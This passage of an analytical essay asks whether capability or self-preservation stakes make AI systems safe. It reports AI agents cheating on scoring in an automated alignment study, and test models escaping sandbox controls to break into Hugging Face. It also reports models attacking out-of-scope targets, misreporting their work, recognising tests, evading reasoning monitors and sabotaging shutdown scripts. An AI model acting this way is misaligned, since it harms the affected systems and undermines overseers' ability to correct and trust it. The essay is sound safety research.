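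The other explanation, goal misgeneralisation, applies even if the reward is right. A system learns a goal that happens to fit its training, then competently pursues it in situations where it no longer fits. If the sickest patient in training always had the bed nearest the door, a robot might learn to go to that bed first. On a ward where the sickest patient was in another bed, it would move and lift just as skilfully but help the wrong patient first.

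### The case that safety is a capability

Many of these mistakes look stupid, and people who think of safety as a capability say that better systems will stop making them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and values, imagined a superintelligence that is told to make people happy, measures happiness by counting smiles, and fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Heylighen cites Bill Hibbard and others, who reply that a machine that reduces happiness to smiling faces is hardly intelligent. By the same reasoning, a more capable care robot would understand that the hospital wants its patients comfortable and awake, and that the pain scores are only a sign of this.

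Heylighen comes close to this view. He thinks models absorb human values from text, and he cites studies in which models that reason better also do better at moral reasoning. Recent chatbots seem to reach the top of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which runs from self-interest through convention to universal principles. Heylighen acknowledges that a model may still choose badly, but he points out that its users may too, and that a model is easier to monitor and retrain than a person. This evidence is weak because it consists mostly of answers to dilemmas, and a model that gives good answers may still act badly.

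AI companies make a related claim. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, "our most aligned model", partly because it better understands what users intend. But OpenAI also credits deliberate changes to the training data and to how it grades the model's behaviour. The claim is therefore that capability gives developers the means to make a system safe if they work at it, which is weaker than saying that capability makes a system safe by itself.

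In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks rose with their general capability. They warned that such benchmarks may simply be measuring capability, in which case the results may not support the claim that safety follows from it. A company could also present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. To separate safety from capability, researchers have to improve a model's safety while keeping its capability about the same.

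### AI systems as safety researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to make other models safer. They chose ten common failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

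An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. Another copy of Claude checked the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

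improvement = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.60 to 0.80 has made half the possible improvement. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined the improvements on three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. With two benchmarks, improvements of 0.8 and 0.2 give √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4, while 0.9 and 0 give 0. They also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's knowledge or its ability to do mathematics or follow instructions.

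For all ten failures, the agents' best-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and, with few exceptions, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

They also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150. But the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would still be about two and a half standard deviations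 above the average.

In a smaller experiment, a slightly weaker model instead trained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best solution, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

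These results support the weaker claim. Other systems were capable of doing the research that made the small models safer, and the small models did not first have to become more capable themselves.

The agents were assigned to fix problems like reward hacking, but some of them also cheated, pursuing a high score instead of the goal. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to see if it would score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated the benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan, and some did more than one of these. No cheating attempt became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

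The largest caveat is that all ten failures already had benchmarks. Agents can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has noticed. Failures that appear only after days of work are also slow to test, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether their gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that, unlike such well-measured problems, much alignment research consists of fuzzy questions whose answers people can't easily check. Even if no AI system sabotaged the research, it could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents noticed. Developers would then release a misaligned system believing they had aligned it.

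### Knowing what people want and wanting it

The reply to Yudkowsky's story leaves out the possibility that a machine could understand that smiles are different from happiness and still count smiles because its training had rewarded that. Similarly, a con man often understands his victim's wishes better than the victim's friends do, but uses that understanding to cheat him. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this point to almost any goal in his orthogonality thesis. The thesis leaves open which goals real systems will have.

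A second argument, instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate aims. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008, and Bostrom after him, argued that aims such as acquiring resources, staying in operation and keeping one's goals unchanged are useful for almost any final goal. A robot can't finish the medicine round if somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it has no fear of death and no body to maintain.

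Suppose finishing the round is worth V to the robot, and there is a chance q that a nurse will switch it off first. Interfering with the switch has a cost c, which includes whatever weight the robot's training gave to obeying people. If interfering removes the risk entirely, the robot gains from it only when

qV > c

If q is 10% and V is 100, the robot interferes when c is 5 but leaves the switch alone when c is 20. Its choice depends on how much reaching the goal is worth, not on what the goal is, so the argument covers many goals. But the argument also shows that a capable system won't necessarily resist. Developers can raise c through training, although a larger V can outweigh the increase.

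Fourie cites a more formal result by Turner and colleagues, who worked out conditions under which the best strategy is to keep options open. Suppose a robot can reach only one outcome if it is switched off, but any of nine others if it stays on. If we rank the ten outcomes at random, there is a 90% chance that the top one requires staying on. Developers don't choose goals at random, though, so the 90% is not a prediction about real robots.

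Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that resources and continued operation may help a system with its task, but whether it seeks them depends on the system and its constraints. Fourie adds that such behaviour can also arise from an unplanned combination of training, instructions and surroundings. He recommends managing these tendencies as a normal feature of advanced AI, because he doubts that technical fixes can eliminate them.

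### Heylighen's objection

Heylighen thinks these arguments fail because of the frame problem. He argues that agents rely heavily on their values to pick out what is relevant, so an agent with one overriding goal and no other values would have nothing to filter with.

Heylighen applies this to Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence that turns the whole world into paperclips. To remove every obstacle, it would first have to list them all, including rust, termites, earthquakes, software bugs and every living person. It would then have to compare remedies that interfere with one another, since replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but introduces rust. He argues that no computer could finish this task. Language models avoid the difficulty by learning human values together with human knowledge. If someone asked a model to design a paperclip factory, he says, there would be zero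 probability that it would propose human flesh as a raw material.

The argument about obstacles is too weak to support its conclusion. An agent can do harm without removing every possible obstacle, because it can deal with each one as it comes up. Chess programs, for example, pursue a single goal and win by looking only a few moves ahead.

An agent also needs to tell what is relevant, but it can do that without having good values. A burglar notices an open window, a sleeping dog and a light next door as quickly as a police officer does. Both learned what matters by living among other people, yet they want different things. A model could learn either set of aims from human writing, which includes crime novels and fraud trial records as well as advice on starting a business.

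Heylighen's figure of zero also assumes that a model does what a typical author would write. But developers then reward models for completing tasks, which makes successful actions more likely whether or not a decent author would have suggested them. Heylighen himself warns that pressure to maximise one measure encourages a system to exploit loopholes, and that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He expects guardrails to prevent such obvious misconduct. But looking for that material is an instrumental goal, so he and Bostrom disagree more about how far harmful intermediate steps would go than about whether they can occur.

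A correlation between intelligence and good values in today's models can't show that the two must go together, so it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible. Heylighen has a better case about what is likely. Language models start from human writing, so their goals are not drawn at random from all possible goals, and a paperclip maximiser is an unlikely result. A more ordinary danger remains, which is that an agent will break rules to get its work done.

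### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that separated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model, similar in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

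Nobody has found evidence that causing damage was one of the agents' goals. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's data for answers to help them pass the test. METR's later analysis found that they seemed more focused on how the test was scored. In both accounts, they pursued success on the test in ways the testers had tried to prevent. Internet access and other people's data were useful intermediate goals, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would have expected.

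OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. METR and Redwood Research published an outside analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (dates from Fortune), so it does not cover the weeks when the behaviour developed.

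A defender of the capability view could say that the agents misunderstood their instructions. In a hacking test, breaking into computers is the assigned task, and an agent may not recognize the limits of the exercise. If so, better understanding would solve the problem.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that misunderstanding only partly explains why AI models break rules. AISI counts an agent as cheating if it tries to reach its goal through an action that is out of scope or explicitly forbidden. Every model it tested on hacking tasks did this at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models often failed to admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. A model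 that calls its own action wrong evidently knows that it was, at least in hindsight. The other cases are ambiguous, since the model might not have understood the rule or might have been hiding what it did.

That month, agents in one of AISI's hacking tests also acted against real systems on the internet. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. The prompt named the networks they could attack and some they could not, but it didn't explain how they could use the open internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause (OpenAI). The programmer Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. IT Brief UK reports that AISI attributed the incident to the agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective.

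The incidents fit two explanations, so we can't tell from them which is right. A stakes theorist could say that these agents broke the rules because they had nothing to lose by it. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent with a great deal to lose would also break the rules if that were the best way to avoid losing it.

### Why two tests point in opposite directions

AISI later built a simulation in which agents could attack targets outside their task without touching any real system. It recorded how often they completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). After the July break-in, OpenAI tested models on difficult or impossible tasks and recorded how often they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives AISI's results, which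 appear below with OpenAI's.

| Model, from oldest to newest | AISI: completed an out-of-scope attack | OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | No figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra behaved much worse than Sol by AISI's measure but much better by OpenAI's. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

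Part of the explanation may be that AISI's figure combines willingness with skill:

rate of completed attacks = rate of attempts × success rate per attempt

Suppose Sol and Astra both attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%. They would then complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs, close to AISI's figures, even though Astra would be no more likely than Sol to attempt one.

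Later evidence confirms a large difference in skill. AISI assigned the models to break into a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra took control in every completed run and Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activities more often than the older models.

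The harm to people who use the software depends on how often a model attempts attacks and how often those attacks succeed. If a model's attacks become four times as likely to succeed, it has to attempt them a quarter as often to keep the harm constant. Capability gains therefore make a system safer only if they reduce how often it attempts harm by a larger factor than they increase its rate of success.

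AISI's findings about instructions are also mixed. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking was an improvement, and it suggests Astra recognised that the action might need approval, but this recognition did not reliably stop it.

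OpenAI's figure of 0% may also understate the risk. If a model shows no failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, or 3% for a hundred trials. OpenAI also modelled its test on a known incident, and a company that has just suffered a break-in has a strong reason to train against that kind of failure. AISI notes that a full assessment would also have to find kinds of failure that earlier models never showed.

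In both tests, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. AISI considers this the main limitation of its simulation. A model might behave well because it suspects that people are watching, or attack freely because it has worked out that the targets aren't real.

Three models from one company can't establish a trend, especially as they differ in training as well as capability. AISI also turned off the filters, so we can't infer from its results how often users of the public version would see such behaviour. The results do count against the claim that a more capable model is safer in every respect, because one clear exception refutes it. Public incidents are weaker evidence of a trend, since the number of reports also rises when companies run more agents, monitor them more closely or become more willing to disclose failures.

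### A model held back and its successor

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI was right to hold it back, but the fault appeared in an update to the model it had just called its most aligned, so further development had not removed the fault.

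OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, nearly two months later. It was clearly more capable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. On AISI's simulated company network, the median time to break in fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment did not improve to match its capability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's safety report on the model, called a system card, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the report, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

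Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the problem to become harder. That goes a little too far, because if a model recognises more of its tests, a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, but not evidence that its behaviour has become worse. The result is still a difficulty for the view that capability gains make AI safe. Recognising a test and evading a monitor are skills, and as a model gets better at them, people become less able to find out whether it is safe.

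## Can a machine be given something to lose?

Some defenders of the stakes view hope that a machine with something of its own to lose would need less watching, because it would have its own reasons to be careful. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) propose building such a machine. They object that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't say whose goals. They argue that an agent in an unpredictable world should have the goal of preserving itself, as organisms do.

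Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes a proposal to give robots an artificial form of homeostasis, so that they can sense peril to their own existence. The researchers behind it expect that such robots would have to develop feelings, or an artificial equivalent, to guide them to safety. That is doubtful, since a robot could detect an overheating motor and switch it off without feeling anything. But a robot may have something to lose even without feelings, as a bacterium does.

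In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) base an argument about safety on this idea. They claim that vulnerability and mortality can lead an agent both to cope with new situations and to care for others. Damasio contributed to the paper, as did Joel Lehman, who had previously argued that machine learning neglects unknown unknowns.

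### What makes an agent mortal

The argument starts with an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which has sensors, actuators such as motors, and a policy that chooses actions based on what it senses. In most simulations, the world can't damage these parts. A simulated robot can fall off a cliff repeatedly and its camera will still work. A physical robot is part of the world it acts in, so the world can change it. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent *sensitive* to a condition if that condition changes how its sensors, policy or actuators work. For example, a ward robot is sensitive to dust if dust clouds its camera.

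A *terminal state* is a state the agent cannot leave. *Integrity* is the agent's ability to avoid terminal states, and *vulnerability* is the extent to which changes in the agent's own parts make a terminal state more likely. Suppose water gets into one of the robot's wheel motors. The robot now steers badly and takes longer to reach its charger, so its battery runs lower on each trip. The damage has made it less able to prevent further trouble, and it may eventually stop in a corridor, unable to charge itself.

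Christov-Moore and colleagues treat a terminal state as the extreme case of irreversibility, which they measure by the time and energy needed to undo a change. Mending a broken glass jar, for example, takes much more of both than putting the lid back on an intact one. Some choices also permanently rule out some futures, so an agent can't rely on trying everything and learning from its mistakes.

A vulnerable agent drifts towards terminal states unless it acts to keep itself going. Christov-Moore and colleagues compare the drive to do so with the self-production of living cells, and they use two mathematical ideas to describe what this drive would make an agent do.

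### Rewards for meeting needs

Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin introduced in 2011, rewards an agent for getting closer to a set point, the best value of some internal variable:

r = k(D₁ − D₂)

Here r is the reward for one step, D₁ is the distance from the set point before the step, D₂ is the distance after it, and k is a constant. Suppose k is 1, the set point for energy is 100 and the agent is at 60. Food that adds 20 reduces the distance from 40 to 20, so the reward is 20. If the agent is already at 100, the same food takes it to 120, and the reward is −20. Some versions square the distance, so that food brings a larger reward when the agent is hungrier. The same food then brings a reward of 40² − 20², or 1,200, when the agent is at 60, but only 400 when it is at 80.

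The total reward is also limited. With the simple distance, an agent that goes from 60 to 100 earns 40 however it divides its meals. If it starves itself to eat again, it first loses what it later regains. A machine that earns a point for every paperclip has no such limit, so a homeostatic goal is less likely to lead to extreme behavior. The agent might still hoard food in case of a shortage.

### Measuring how many options an agent has

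The second idea is empowerment, which measures how much influence an agent has over its future:

E = max I(A; S)

A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S is the state that results, and I is the information that A carries about S. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach, so four states give 2 bits and eight give 3. Empowerment is zero in a terminal state, because the agent stays there whatever it does.

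An agent with many possible futures has no empowerment if it can't choose between them. Suppose a lift has four buttons, and each button sends it to one of the same four floors at random. A passenger could end up on any of those floors but has zero empowerment, because the choice of button has no effect on where the lift goes.

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent with more empowerment has more ways of avoiding terminal states. Empowerment depends on the length of time considered. A robot with a low battery may have the most options over the next minute if it is in the middle of the ward, but it has more options over the next day if it goes to its charger now.

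### The claimed route to generalisation and care

An agent that wants to keep its options open for a long time can't just memorise responses, because its surroundings will change. Christov-Moore and colleagues think it would have to learn what causes what, and that this knowledge would carry over to new situations. For example, if someone moves a robot's charger, a memorised route will no longer lead to it, but a robot that knows what charges its battery can look for another socket.

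They also think sensitivity makes deeper adaptation possible. A persistent threat to the agent's integrity would act as stress, a signal that it should revise its policy or its model of the world more radically. They don't believe designers can make an agent open to such changes without also making it vulnerable to damage.

The route to care has two parts. First, other agents can expand or limit what an agent can do in the future. If a nurse can repair the robot's wheel, the robot has a reason to keep her able to work. Second, a vulnerable agent doesn't fully control even its own body, so it may come to treat anything that reliably coordinates with it as part of itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe a "slippery slope" from coordination to care, which would end with the robot protecting the nurse much as it protects its own arm.

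Both parts give the patients who most need care the weakest claim to it. If care depends on usefulness, an unconscious patient has little claim because they add nothing to the robot's options. A delirious patient has little claim if care depends on reliable coordination, because they are among the least predictable people on the ward.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect an agent that has learned about irreversibility to be cautious about drastic actions. But the agent has a direct reason to avoid only actions that permanently reduce its own options. A patient's death is irreversible, yet it may leave the robot with as many options as before.

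### Agents that share food

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether simulated agents with needs help each other. They based their simplest world on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one of them could reach it. One agent, the possessor, has food and either eats it or passes it to its partner, which can't act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low, and only food restores it. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

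Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor:

- one whose reward depends only on its own energy
- one that can also see its partner's energy
- one whose partner's need counts towards its own, although it can't see the partner's energy
- one that has both the sight and the coupling

With coupling, the possessor tries to reduce a combined distance from the set points:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

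They trained each kind 20 times. Possessors without coupling rarely passed food, whether or not they could see the partner's need. With coupling, both agents stayed alive much longer, in runs of up to 2,000 steps. A coupled possessor that couldn't see its partner's energy passed food often, whether the partner needed it or not. One that could see it passed food more selectively, in response to need.

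We can see why by looking one step ahead. With the values that Yoshida and Man chose, going from low to high energy reduces an agent's distance by about 2.94. With coupling, a well-fed possessor that feeds a hungry partner gains half of this, or 1.47. By not eating, it also runs a 10% risk of becoming hungry itself, which increases its distance by 0.29 on average, so passing the food is worthwhile. Without coupling, the possessor runs the same risk and gains nothing, so its best policy is never to help, even when it can see that its partner is starving.

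The result held in two harder worlds. In one, the possessor had to fetch food along a row of five squares and carry it to its partner. In the other, both agents moved around an open field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. These experiments are still very small, with networks of 16 to 64 units per layer and at most 20 million training steps.

Yoshida and Man then removed the possessor's direct access to its partner's energy. Instead, each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The possessor learned from its own expressions which ones went with which energy levels, and used this to interpret its partner's. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the row of five squares, with and without this learning.

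| Possessor | With learning | Without learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the partner's expression, no coupling | 356 | 368 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Sees the expression, with coupling | 2,625 | 1,125 |

In this world, a partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps. The uncoupled possessors therefore gave their partners almost nothing. Coupling helped even when the possessor hadn't learned to read expressions, which Yoshida and Man didn't expect and can't yet explain.

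The method works because energy affects expression in the same way in both agents. A robot can't learn from its own battery what a patient's grimace means. Coupling could also lead back to the sedated ward, because a robot that reads distress from patients' faces could sedate them to reduce the distress it sees. Yoshida and Man's agents couldn't take this shortcut because they could change a partner's expression only by changing the partner's energy.

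### An agent that frees its pet

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, found a simple kind of help in an agent that had no needs. Their maximum occupancy principle holds that agents try to pass through as wide a variety of actions and states as possible. On this view, according to *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), rewarding states are a means of continuing to live and explore, rather than the purpose of living. The agent maximises the expected sum, over all future steps t, of

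γᵗ × [α × H(action) + β × H(next state)]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The weights α and β set how much the agent values variety in its own actions and in the states that follow them, and γ is a discount factor. Death ends all variety, so the agent avoids it without a separate reward for survival.

In one test, an agent and a pet move around a grid of 25 squares. A fence across the middle stops the pet but not the agent, which can open or close the fence with a lever in one corner. The pet moves at random. Neither has an energy level, and neither can die. Averaged over 70 runs of 2,000 steps each, the agent left the fence open about half the time when β was 0 and nearly all the time when β was 1.

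The agent's moves always have the intended result, so the only unpredictable part of the next state is where the pet goes. This means β sets how much the pet's freedom counts. A pet next to the open fence can have nine possible moves, including staying put, which adds ln 9, or 2.20, to the agent's total when β is 1. With the fence closed, it has at most six, which adds at most ln 6, or 1.79.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, and Christov-Moore and colleagues emphasise that the agent had no explicit goal of helping. The claim about the goal is technically correct, since β applies to anything unpredictable. But the researchers included the pet's position in the agent's state and made the pet the only random thing in the agent's world. Unpredictability is also a poor measure of welfare, because a pet running around in panic would count for as much as a pet at play.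 In another test, some agents with β above 0 were also drawn to a room that moved them around at random.

### Coupling or vulnerability

Taken together, the two sets of experiments allow a rough comparison.

| | The other's condition counts in the agent's goal | It does not count |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can run out of energy (Yoshida and Man) | Feeds its partner | Rarely feeds its partner |
| Nothing can harm the agent (Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues) | Leaves the fence open nearly all the time | Leaves it open about half the time |

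In both rows, the agent helped when the other's condition counted in its goal. Vulnerability was neither necessary nor sufficient for help. The rows come from different experiments with different goals, so a better test would repeat the food-sharing experiment with a coupled possessor that never gets hungry. Judging by the arithmetic, it would probably help even more readily, because it would lose nothing by passing food.

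In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, an earlier version of their study, Yoshida and Man (2024) concluded that helping seems to require some motivation beyond each individual's homeostasis. In their experiments, they supplied that motivation by writing it into the reward. Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument requires vulnerable agents to develop it themselves, and neither set of experiments shows this happening.

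The food-sharing experiments don't refute them either, because their argument concerns agents that look far ahead. In the open field, an agent has an accident about once every 2,000 steps and then needs its partner to rescue it, so it has a selfish reason to keep the partner alive. But Yoshida and Man used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes such distant rewards practically worthless. A more far-sighted agent might have helped its partner.

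The evidence on flexibility is similar. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put a simulated mouse in a small world with a cat, an obstacle and some food. One version followed the maximum occupancy principle, and another earned a point for every step it stayed alive. Both could starve or be eaten by the cat. The first mouse lured the cat around the obstacle in both directions about equally often. The second eventually went clockwise about 90% of the time. Since both mice were mortal, mortality can't explain why the first was more flexible.

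Vulnerability made behaviour more purposeful. In another world, an agent following the principle roamed through four rooms when it had plenty of energy and headed straight for food when its energy ran low. An agent that maximised empowerment mostly went back and forth between the middle of a room and its food. Christov-Moore and colleagues favour empowerment but accept that other measures, including maximum occupancy, might also serve their purpose. The agents in these worlds never faced an event that the designers hadn't planned for, so the claim about generalisation is largely untested.

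### Whether a simulated death is a loss

In the food-sharing world, a possessor that lets its partner starve also ends its own run. The reward formula still gives a selfish, well-fed possessor no reason to help. It is already as close to its set point as it can get, so continuing can't increase its total reward and may reduce it. When the run ends, its rewards stop, so by its own measure it loses nothing by dying.

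Designers could add a penalty for dying, or use the maximum occupancy principle, under which a dead agent loses all future variety. Enactivists would probably still object, because the computer is unharmed and the program starts another run. They objected similarly to the robot whose "thirst" could reach its maximum without anything drying out.

Christov-Moore and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They don't count a state as terminal if the agent can expect an outside reset, and they want simulations in which more of the agent is at risk. Wear might blur its sensors or weaken its motors, and damage might erase memories or alter the policy itself. A functionalist could accept such an agent as vulnerable if its failures really impaired it, but an enactivist would want the machinery itself to be at risk.

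Giving a machine a body doesn't automatically give it much to lose. If a hospital backs up its robot's software every night, a fall down the stairs destroys only the robot's body and one day's memories. To give the robot more to lose, the hospital would have to stop making backups. But then an accident could wipe out everything the robot had learned. Staff also couldn't restore an earlier version if they found a dangerous fault, so the ward would be less safe in that respect at least.

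### Resistance to shutdown

A machine that tries to keep itself going might also resist being switched off. Some models have resisted shutdown without built-in stakes. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that in a 2025 test by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. Chin attributes such behaviour to the pursuit of an assigned goal, not to a survival drive.

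Built-in stakes would add a second reason to resist. In the earlier example, a robot interferes with its switch if the chance of shutdown times the value of its task exceeds the cost of interfering, or qV > c. If shutdown also costs the robot L in its own terms, the condition becomes

q(V + L) > c

With q at 10%, V at 100 and c at 20, the robot left the switch alone. If L is 150, the left side rises from 10 to 25, which is more than c, so the robot interferes.

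L would depend partly on whether the robot expected anyone to switch it on again. Palisade's tests suggest that this matters even for present models, which resisted shutdown more when told that they would never run again. A hospital could reduce L by reliably restarting its robots after maintenance. But this would not help when the hospital wanted to scrap a dangerous robot, which is when it would most need the switch to work.

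Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge the risk but reply that an agent powerful enough to reshape the world, with no stake in it, may be more dangerous. They also suggest that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share some of our priorities. That is possible for a robot that relies on the hospital for repairs. But two agents that both want to stay alive may each care only about their own survival, and their interests conflict when one wants to shut the other down.

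### Power at other people's expense

Empowerment creates a similar conflict. Suppose a robot and a nurse each control two doors, which can be open or closed. Each can choose between four combinations, so each has 2 bits of empowerment over the doors. If the robot takes control of all four doors, it can choose between 16 combinations and has 4 bits, while the nurse has none. A robot that maximized only its own empowerment would therefore take control of the nurse's doors.

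Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that such behaviour often backfires. An agent that takes options from others loses what they could have achieved together and makes everyone more vulnerable. If only the nurse can repair the robot, her freedom to move around the ward may be worth more to it than two extra doors. But they limit this claim to agents that depend on each other enough, and capability can reduce that dependence. A robot that learns to repair itself no longer needs the nurse for repairs, so on this account its reasons to care about her could weaken as it became more capable.

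A more basic objection is that predators are vulnerable and mortal too. A cat has to maintain its energy, and it may predict a mouse's movements very well, but it uses these predictions to catch the mouse. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that solitary ways of life may be local optima, which beat any slightly different strategy but not a more cooperative one further away. Even so, cats have survived this way for a very long time, and a machine might do the same. Cooperation doesn't remove the problem, since wolves cooperate to kill deer. Both the cat and the nurse can die, so mortality doesn't explain why only the nurse looks after the weak. Darwin's social instincts, which are a form of coupling, explain it better.

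### Character without good values

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) uses Aristotle's account of virtue to argue that an artificial system would need three things to have a character of its own: a body to regulate, which would give it stakes; a continuous history in which its emotional episodes could accumulate; and a model of itself that connected this history to lasting values. Without these, good behaviour might be only compliance that looked stable.

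Yet, as Zare points out, a system could meet all three conditions and still organise itself around indefensible ends. A gangster who would die for his brothers has plenty to lose, a long history and firm values. Stakes might make a machine's dispositions more stable, but if those dispositions were bad, they would be harder to correct.

Zare also describes experiments that changed the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 without giving it anything to lose. Researchers altered the model's internal representations of emotion concepts, which changed how often it resorted to blackmail, flattered users or exploited flaws in its reward. The experiments show that researchers can change some safety-related behaviour in a model that has no body to maintain, but they don't show that the model felt anything or had a lasting character.

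### Machines that could spread

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) warns that self-maintaining machines could be dangerous without being intelligent. Living agents took energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves long before they could think. Hossaini calls machines with the same abilities "biodigital agents" and fears that they could spread like smallpox or zebra mussels. Lehman and colleagues used the mussels as an example of the robustness that AI lacks, but the same robustness makes an invasive species hard to remove.

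Hossaini proposes engineering standards that would limit machines' ability to take energy directly from their environment. Audits of energy use could detect agents that emerged unplanned, and containment methods could come from epidemiology. Hossaini also suggests that such agents might already exist on the internet, but gives no example.

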